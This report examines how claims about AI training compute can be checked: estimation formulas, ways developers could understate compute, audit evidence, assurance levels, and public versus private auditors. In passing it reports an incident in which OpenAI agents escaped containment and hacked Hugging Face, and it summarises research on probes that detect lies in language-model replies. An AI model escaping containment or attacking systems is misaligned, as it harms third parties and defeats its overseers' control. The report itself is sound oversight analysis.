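# Who may check AI training compute claims: auditor access, confidentiality and investigatory powers

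## Training compute claims and why someone must check them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that AI chips use. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. Developers count these operations themselves. A developer makes a compute claim when it states how much training compute a model used, or only that the model stayed below some limit. Legal duties in the European Union and some US states now depend on such claims.

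Lawmakers chose this number for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, it rises with what models can do, and it is large only for companies that can afford a great many chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives these reasons and adds that outsiders can verify the figure, though that is doubtful. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), describes the number as a first filter, which picks out the models that deserve a notification and a closer look. Nobody proposes to treat it as a measure of danger in itself. But because developers calculate the number themselves, the filter is only as reliable as their calculations.

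### Two ways to estimate the figure

One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. For the NVIDIA H100, the chip on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, it is close to 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and about double that for 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak which the chips reach. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. At an assumed 40%, Meta's 16,384 H100s would perform about 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second and need 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Over the same 67 days, the total would be 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 5.7 × 10^25 at 60%. Anyone can roughly count chips and days, but utilisation is much harder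 to see from outside and can change the result by a factor of three.

The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to correct the parameters takes about four more, which gives the six. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation that accounts for the very long texts used in part of the training gives 4.06 × 10^25, close to the shortcut's result. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the calculation counts only those active parameters.

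The two methods give similar answers when full information is available. When some inputs are guesses, the answers can differ by up to a factor of two, according to Erben and colleagues, who would have developers report both. EU rules are looser. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 (European Commission, 2025) lets a provider use either a hardware-based or an architecture-based approach, so long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. That margin is sensible for engineers, but it also means that a company can report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's legal threshold.

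Both formulas leave open which operations belong in the total. This mattered less a few years ago, when pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90% to 99% of training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning, on text generated by other models, and on distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues would rather leave it out, because the data can serve many models and an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote it. They also consider a developer that trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one, whose total could be counted as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. They recommend counting only the largest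 component, but concede that a developer could use that rule to hide compute. Two honest people with the same logs may therefore reach different totals, so a verifier (whoever checks the claim, a government inspector or a private auditor) has to know which definition the developer used before calling a figure false.

### What hangs on the figure

Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52(1), the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model crosses this threshold or when the provider knows that it will, whichever comes first. Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce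 systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the European Commission, its AI Office, which supervises these providers, has had the power to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026.

A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The threshold mostly determines who must act first. If a model is above 10^25, the provider must come forward and make its case, but if it is below, the Commission must find the model and justify designating it.

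Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows that a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. The first compute claim that reaches the Commission may therefore be a forecast, with no logs yet to check it against. The Commission may also have a great many claims to check, as they projected that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold by 2026, though their range ran from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

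US state law uses that higher number. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets transparency, safety framework and incident reporting duties for "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Crossing the compute threshold does not bring every incident under such a law. After OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, the state said the incident fell short of SB 53's separate reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). But a model below the compute threshold does not meet the law's definition of a frontier model at all.

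At 40% utilisation, a cluster like Meta's would pass the EU threshold in about 18 days and the Californian one in almost six months. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the number that Elon Musk's xAI had installed in Memphis by July 2024, would pass the Californian threshold in 29 days.

### Why outsiders get the figure wrong

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training, but Anthropic's chief science officer gave some figures on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan used the figure to argue that better algorithms have made compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares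 Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports.

Kaplan's figure of "under 10^26" would put most of the year's Claude models outside California's definition of a frontier model, though the law still covers the company if even one of its models is over. The figure doesn't show whether a model is over the EU threshold, since a model at 7 × 10^25 would be under 10^26 but seven times that threshold. Kaplan also said only "most" and did not name any exceptions.

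The day after the post, a user of the forum LessWrong opened a thread about it, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), and Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes outside estimates of training compute, revised his own. He had put Anthropic's Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is what the formula gives for his assumptions of about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. To fit Kaplan's statement, he now guessed 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. He also changed his assumed number format from 8 bits to 16 and lowered his guess at utilisation. His original and revised guesses are all plausible, but an estimate that falls by three quarters to fit a company's statement is not a check on that company.

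Nesov's guesses for larger models have the same weakness. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the essay with his earlier estimates, gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", from Anthropic's most capable line. If that is right, Mythos 5 is far over both legal thresholds, but nobody outside Anthropic can check.

Corrections from the companies have been informal as well. In early 2025, after the business-school professor Ethan Mollick published a piece on new models, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025) reposted the correction on his blog. The correction may well have been accurate, but it came with no documents, and Mollick had no right to ask for any.

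A developer's total spending reveals little about the size of a single training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). A run of 10^26 FLOP takes around 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At an assumed $2 per hour, used only to give a sense of scale, that run would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. The rest goes on serving customers, experiments and other models, so doubling the size of the run would barely change the total. Chip counts have a similar problem, because some leading developers rent most of the computing capacity they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore has to treat the capacity each developer uses, which it estimates, separately from the capacity each one owns.

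The claim that outsiders can verify training compute may hold for the verifier Erben and colleagues had in mind, who has hardware records or help from the cloud company that rented out the chips. It does not hold for someone working from prices, benchmark scores and press reports. The summary of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins with "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." The company has started to publish how it allocates its compute and plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data, but these steps are voluntary and it could stop taking them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, disclose their evidence and public bodies verify what they say, which is the harder part for compute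 figures.

### Understated figures and undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways a compute claim can fail, because the two call for different evidence. A developer may declare a model but understate its compute, or it may carry out a large training run and never declare it.

A developer can understate its training compute by changing one figure. If a model used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, reporting 32% instead would reduce the total to 9.6 × 10^25, below California's threshold. The false figure would not look odd, because 32% is well within the normal range. Asking for both estimates makes this harder, because the developer would also have to understate the parameters or the tokens by a fifth and keep both estimates consistent with every other document that mentions them. Leaving out a stage of training would have the same effect as a false utilisation figure, and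 would be easier to defend afterwards as an interpretation of the rules. In either case, the verifier at least knows which model to ask about, and roughly when and where the developer trained it.

An undeclared run leaves no figure to test, so the verifier has to account for what all the large clusters were doing, including those of companies that have never filed anything. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Erben and colleagues suggest a public register of big clusters, a duty on cloud companies to identify their largest customers, and protection for whistleblowers. They would also look for models that perform too well for the compute their makers report. This test gets weaker as algorithms improve, because outsiders can't tell an efficient model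 from an under-reported one. If Kaplan's numbers are right, it might have wrongly flagged several Claude models.

### What a check depends on

Whichever failure the verifier suspects, the check begins with records. The most useful is probably the scheduler log, which shows which jobs ran on a computing cluster, on which chips and for how long. If nobody kept it, there may be little left to audit. Someone must also be allowed to read the log. Governments can send their own inspectors or rely on accredited auditors, which are private firms approved by a public or supervisory body that can withdraw its approval. A developer with something to hide will not volunteer incriminating records, so the regulator needs powers to compel disclosure, such as a formal information request or an inspection without warning. Penalties for false answers must also exceed what the developer would save by avoiding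 its duties.

Honest developers also have reasons to withhold the records that prove a compute figure. Those records can reveal the model's size, the amount of training data and the cluster's efficiency, which competitors would like to know and the law may protect as trade secrets. A developer will resist showing them to anyone who might leak them, and a court may side with the developer. The chips may also be in another country, where an inspector from the EU or California has no right to enter the facility.

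## What an auditor must see to test a compute figure

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a language model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth below the EU threshold. Its file contains both of the usual estimates, and they agree:

6 × 100 billion parameters × 13.3 trillion tokens ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP

20,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 40% utilisation × 11.6 days ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The chips actually trained the model for 30 days, and the total was about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 2.6 times the reported figure and more than double the threshold. The developer reported a shorter run, and cut the reported token count from about 34.6 trillion to 13.3 trillion so that the other formula would give the same answer. It reported the parameter count, the number of chips and the utilisation accurately.

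### The figure and the documents behind it

An auditor who has only the compute figure can check whether it is plausible, and in this case it is. Neither the model's performance nor an outsider's estimate would prove it wrong. Sharing only the figure reveals little about the developer, though a competitor could use it to make a rough estimate of the training cost. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, puts the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million.

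An auditor also needs the documents behind the number. Erben and colleagues list what a provider should be ready to hand over: the cluster specification for each training stage, the measured utilisation, the estimation method and its assumptions, the duration, and the architecture with its parameter counts. They cite two sections of Meta's paper on Llama 3 to illustrate such documentation, but those sections omit the specific training timeline, which the developer in the example falsified.

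Documents like these are good for finding honest mistakes, such as leaving out a stage of training, using the peak speed for the wrong number format, or miscounting synthetic data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 unpublished samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But a competitor could also learn from the documents how many parameters the model has and how much data went into it. Erben and colleagues consider these details more sensitive than utilisation, which is one reason they prefer the hardware method for regulation.

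In Chapter 6 of their study, Erben and colleagues consider how well a regulator could check compute figures by comparing estimates. They think the Commission could do this under its existing powers, because the AI Act obliges providers to document their training compute and lets the Commission request the documents. If the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate differed by more than a factor of 10, they would treat that as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could also make its own estimate, for example by using the energy consumed in training to work out how many hours the chips ran. But Erben and colleagues concede that none of this would detect fraudulent reporting, since the provider supplies the inputs. To verify the compute directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

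Smaller gaps are hard to interpret because honest estimates also differ. Across 23 models in the study, the two kinds of estimate differed by a factor of 1.4, plus or minus 0.68. The example's factor of 2.6 falls between the maximum of about 2 for honest estimates and the implausible factor of 10. This gap is too large to attribute to the choice of method and far outside the Commission's 30% margin, but it would not count as evidence of non-compliance under the study's test. The developer's own two estimates agree, so the auditor would see the gap only by comparing a true estimate with a false one.

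A developer might need to falsify only one of the two estimates. The study's draft guidance would settle on their harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the smaller number. Suppose the developer gave the true hardware estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP but understated the tokens, so that the parameter estimate came to 6.5 × 10^24. The harmonic mean would be 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and the estimates would differ by a factor of 3.2. A regulator that used this average would do better to question any gap above a factor of 2.

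### Logs, staff and the cluster itself

The scheduler log is the first of the developer's own records to contradict the file. It would show that the job was allocated 20,000 chips for 30 days. Even at 20% utilisation, the bottom of the usual range, that comes to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer could not bring the figure under the threshold by claiming low utilisation.

The developer could still dispute what the chips were doing. The Commission's guidelines exclude evaluations and exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. The developer might say that it finished the model after 11.6 days and spent the other 18.4 on such work. The guidelines also exclude recomputation, in which chips repeat operations to save memory, so the developer might cite that too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example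 of an operator that claims 10^25 FLOP for a training run in which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the 2.1 × 10^25 in our example included recomputation on that scale, about 1.4 × 10^25 would still count, which is over the threshold. To test the research claim, the auditor would need the settings of each job and the training log, which records the model's progress step by step.

These logs expose much more than the disputed figure. A scheduler log for a whole cluster shows which experiments the developer ran, in what order and on what scale, including some for models it has not announced. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept aggregated metrics instead (average number of chips, utilisation and total runtime). They note that some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and logs for each chip become unwieldy. But total runtime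 is the number that the developer in the example changed. A scheduler log with a line for each job is far smaller than a log for each chip, and it would be enough to show the 30 days.

The developer also writes these logs, if it keeps them, and could falsify them, though that would take more work than changing a number in a report. At the failure rate that Erben and colleagues give, 20,000 chips would have about 110 failures in 11.6 days and 290 in 30 days. Many of those would leave traces elsewhere, in restart records or repair tickets, and a forger would have to account for them all. The chips' own counters are also open to doubt. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that the counters sit on hardware that the operator controls, and that tamper-resistant ways to read them do not exist yet.

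Staff accounts are harder to falsify than records. An engineer who worked on the run will probably remember whether it took 12 days or a month, and an auditor can ask several people separately who was on call in the third week. Interviews are also the quickest way to learn what a cryptic job name means. They prove little on their own, because few employees know the total compute and people often remember numbers poorly. An employee may also reveal something the developer would have redacted from a log, such as an unreleased model, and the developer can't take it back.

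Developers can keep this sort of access very narrow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The investigation did not concern training compute, but a compute auditor who relies on the developer's goodwill should probably expect similar terms.

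With direct access to the cluster, an auditor can copy the logs from the machines, count the chips and rerun a piece of the training to measure its speed. In the example, the rerun would not help, because the 40% utilisation in the file is true and 13.3 trillion tokens really would take 11.6 days at that speed. The copied logs would help, and so would any checkpoints (saved copies of the half-trained model) dated after the run had supposedly ended. Without stored records, an auditor who visits the cluster in June cannot tell what it computed in January. This level of access is also the most dangerous for the developer, because someone who has it might be able to take the model's weights (its trained parameters), its code or its customers' data. Losing any of these would harm the developer far more than disclosing a compute figure.

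### Evidence from outside the developer's files

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company keeps its own records for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues think these records would let a regulator check the size of a training run without relying on the developer's reports. In the example, an invoice for 20,000 chips over 30 days would be enough to reopen the case. But an invoice gives only an upper limit on the size of the run, because it covers everything the customer did with the chips. It is also weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company are closely tied or are the same firm, and a determined developer could split its training among several cloud companies.

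Electricity bills have the same weakness. At an assumed one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the example's cluster would use 5.6 gigawatt-hours in 11.6 days and 14.4 in 30. The higher bill could come from a longer training run or from other work after the declared run, since developers rarely leave 20,000 chips idle. The auditor therefore has to find out what else the chips were used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The operator declares all the uses of its chips, the auditor verifies them, partly by rerunning some of the work, and the two compare the total with what the chips could have done in that time. In the example, the developer would have to show 18.4 days of other work for 20,000 chips, and that work would have to hold up when the auditor reran part of it.

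A meter on the power supply could help with this, since it seems better at showing what kind of work the chips did than how much. Kimpson and colleagues got weak results on quantity. They measured NVIDIA A100 chips and calculated how much hidden computation a power trace could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most computation the machine could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format. When they also let the verifier rerun the declared work and imposed other restrictions, the figure fell to 0.059.

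The results are much stronger for identifying the kind of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a facility-wide meter that caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current supplied to real hardware. Its detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. But the detector can fail without any warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records what permitted work looks like.

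A meter would be well suited to finding the lie in the example, which is about duration, because it would show training on day 12 and for two and a half weeks after that. But somebody would have to install it before the run began. The developer might object to that too, since researchers have recovered details of a model's architecture from the magnetic emissions of the chip that ran it.

### Four levels of assurance

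An audit would include more of this evidence the less the auditor is prepared to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits on this basis into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels cover a company's safety and security as a whole, so the table shows only the parts that bear on a compute claim. The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and those for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

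| Level | Evidence about compute | Undisclosed training runs | Feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The company's statements about its training | Not detected | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates compute | Not detected | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Detailed logs and compute accounting, with cryptographic proof of origin | Major ones detected | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
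| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, inspections at short notice | Even fairly small ones detected | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The false file would pass an AAL-1 audit, which takes a few weeks to a few months, because the auditor accepts what the company says largely at face value. The auditor first sees logs at AAL-2, where the result would depend on who chose the sample. If the developer chose it, every page would come from the first 11.6 days. If the auditor picked ten days at random from a 90-day quarter that included the whole run, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one fell in the hidden part. Even so, Brundage and colleagues warn that AAL-2 cannot detect sophisticated fraud, because the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

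An AAL-3 audit would very likely expose the example, because the auditor has the authority to examine any system or decision, follows the company for several years, and can account for all its large training runs. Deception that goes undetected at that level mostly involves compromising the monitoring itself or collusion between several parties. AAL-4 is meant to hold up even against a well-resourced company that exploits every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may require government involvement, and they envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the US and China.

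For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and they want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They say that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take compute claims on trust, so a company could pass the recommended audit with its compute figure essentially untested. But a regulator that only wants to test one figure does not need all of AAL-3. For the run in the example, the scheduler log, the training log and a cloud invoice would provide most of the evidence, and none of them requires years of monitoring.

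### Can data or computing power replace access?

Brundage and colleagues assume that more access gives more confidence. Developers resist access, so it would be useful to know whether an auditor can make up for limited access with something else. Goyal and colleagues tested this in three simulated audits, where access ranged from a finished model's answers alone to the internal layers that produce them. They did not test compute claims, and they left logs and documentation to future work.

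In each audit, a small neural network called a probe acted as the auditor. The researchers varied how much of the model the probe could see, how much data it had, and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

One audit measured unfairness in 1,650 small classifiers as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Seeing inside the model hardly mattered, reducing the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's answers alone gave a good estimate, so data and computing power replaced access to its inside. This is unsurprising because the gap is a property of the answers.

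Another audit used probes to detect lies in the replies of four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Scores ran from 0.5, no better than guessing, to 1, a perfect separation of lies from honest replies. A probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer. Thirty times as much data therefore almost made up for the missing layer on average, and for Mistral it could do so fully. Computing power was a poor substitute, since making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035 when it had all the transcripts. The probes did poorly on types of lie they had not been trained on. Even with full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

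The remaining audit most closely resembles checking a false compute claim. A developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, which the researchers had chosen to make the answer wrong but hard to detect. The probe was used to detect these substitutes, using about 1,500 small classifiers. With access to only the final answers, it scored about 0.50, however many queries it made and however large it was. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe also had the raw number behind each answer, by another 0.06 with the last internal layer, and by 0.05 with the first. More data helped only once the probe had some of this access. By analogy, another hundred documents based on the same false token count would not help the auditor in our example, but one line of the scheduler log would help a great deal.

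## Government inspectors or accredited private auditors

Three kinds of people could check a developer's scheduler logs and invoices. A state inspector works for the regulator. A hired auditor works for a private firm that the developer chooses and pays. An appointed auditor also works for a private firm, but the regulator chooses or approves them and may pay them too. The three differ in what they can demand, how well they know computing clusters, who can dismiss them, what they cost, and whether a developer with confidential information is willing to give them access.

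If the developer in the example refused to produce the log, an inspector could formally demand it and threaten a fine. A hired auditor has only a contract and any additional access granted by statute. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds records without good reason, as financial auditors do. That would warn the report's readers, but it would not produce the log. An appointed auditor has a better chance of obtaining it if the regulator backs the audit with its own powers.

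### Public inspectors and the staff they would need

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for public bodies. It compares who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine audit regimes, nearly all of them American. Officials did more of this work in industries where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where claims were expensive to verify, where the evidence was sensitive and where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, officials take a large part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body mainly supervises the auditors.

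Stein and colleagues explain the pattern through incentives. An auditor selected by the client has a reason to be lenient, because the client decides whether to use them again. If the state appoints the auditor and makes that decision, the auditor has a reason to do good work. Officials answer to the public and can hold security clearances and legal mandates, but public bodies are slow to hire and to reallocate money.

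The study describes who audits what today and, as it states, does not measure which arrangement catches more cheats. Its scoring also places AI only within a wide range. The study rated each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as risk, market concentration and the sensitivity of the evidence, then averaged the ratings. Accounting, where private firms do most of the auditing, scored 1.43, aviation 2.43 and cybersecurity at nuclear plants 2.66. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86. At the low end it resembles industries that rely on private auditors, and at the high end the case for public inspectors is stronger than it is for cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

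For AI, they recommend that officials take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or involve national security, while private firms under public supervision could audit a company's governance and most of its security. They mention audits of computing resources as a new type but do not assign them to either group. By their criteria, a compute audit falls between the two. A leaked scheduler log would hurt the developer but give an attacker little help, which favours private auditors. However, they would accept auditors chosen by the company only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised, and people still disagree about how to count synthetic data and merged models. This suggests using a private auditor appointed by the regulator.

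Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the US would need hundreds of public staff for AI audits. They scaled the headcounts of existing regulators to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Scaling aviation's 1,800 auditing staff gave 600 to 900, and scaling the 1,200 for medical devices gave 100 to 200. They call this a rough first estimate. It is even rougher for compute claims, because that workload depends on the number of large training runs rather than the industry's revenue. A team that only checked compute figures could probably be much smaller.

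The EU's AI Office has far fewer people than that, and compute is a small part of its job. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that the office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, citing Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament. Most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. That background is useful for spotting doctored logs, but it doesn't necessarily include knowledge of how developers schedule training runs.

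The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030. That is close to the Office's present total, but the recommendation covers only the people who supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If most of those people now work in the safety unit, the Office has about 40 of them and would have to grow the group about fourfold. If 200 models passed the EU threshold, well within the range that Erben and colleagues projected, 40 people would have five models each and would have to supervise every duty in the AI Act, not just the compute figure.

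The EU's AI Office is hiring but has found it difficult. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the Office planned to recruit another 53 people, partly to run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out AI systems under supervision. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with. At least two of the Office's staff had moved to the institute that year. Most people who can audit a cluster of 20,000 chips can also build one, and developers pay them more than any government does.

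Developers have reasons both to trust and to distrust a government inspector. An inspector has no rival developers as clients and faces legal penalties for leaking. But an inspector checking one figure may notice an unrelated violation, and some companies will worry about which other parts of the government might see the file.

### Private auditors and an "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues would have private firms do most of the auditing. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and can't adapt as quickly as the technology changes. They also see a danger in giving government all the power over AI oversight, since it already regulates, enforces and runs national security. Private auditors would spread that power among organisations that are likely to fail in different ways.

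They also want the auditors to be supervised, though. Governments would set minimum standards for competence and independence and enforce consequences for negligent audits. A non-profit body would sit between the government and the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the US. The body would write the standards, subject to the government's final approval. It would also accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and withdraw accreditation. Because it would not be a government department, it could pay more than government salaries. One way it could inspect an audit is to give a second auditor the same access and have them repeat it.

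Private auditors are scarce too, which weakens the argument about expertise. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on third-party assessments of frontier AI when they wrote. By their figures, the non-profit METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, had more than 100 technical staff. Few of these people specialise in compute. Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations, which would be obvious candidates for the new work. They therefore have an interest in the argument, although that doesn't make it wrong.

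Private firms can grow faster than government inspectorates because they can subcontract. A large accounting firm could lead an audit and hire a few cluster engineers for the technical work. The developer would normally pay for the audit, which would cost $1 million or more at AAL-2. Companies are also used to showing secrets to private outsiders, such as financial auditors and potential buyers. But if a compute auditor has several clients, the same person might see the training plans of two direct competitors, which is a less familiar problem.

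Brundage and colleagues discuss auditor independence at greater length than any of these issues. They point to Enron and the German payments company Wirecard, whose auditors missed major frauds, and to Boeing's 737 MAX, where the regulator left too much of the certification to Boeing. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and impose waiting periods on people who move between developers and audit firms. Audit firms could sell consulting only if they kept it strictly separate from their audits, and their fees could not depend on their findings.

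Brundage and colleagues doubt that these rules are enough while the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, because the auditor will want to be hired again. For an AAL-3 audit, someone other than the developer has to pay. This could be an insurer, the developer's business customers, or a fund that a regulator runs and finances with a levy on the industry. They do not choose among these options because they found little evidence on how well any of them works. A trial with factories in India is one of the few pieces of evidence they cite.

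### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the water and air, and sends a report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on this system with the regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

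On paper, the old system had most of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

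The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system that changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
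- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. They found 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%, so 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance. The false readings tended to be just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than a spotless result. About 37% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 10% of the repeat readings.

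Under the new system, the gap between reported and actual compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear once the regulator began to receive accurate reports.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the factory had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. A regulator that puts all its effort into screening auditors for honesty and competence may be addressing the wrong problem.

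Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because they introduced them together and had too few factories to test each one alone. Some would probably fail alone. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work no matter how many readings someone repeated. Comparing the two years suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but the comparison was not randomised. The trial also lasted only two years, which is too short to show whether factories and their assigned auditors would eventually have colluded.

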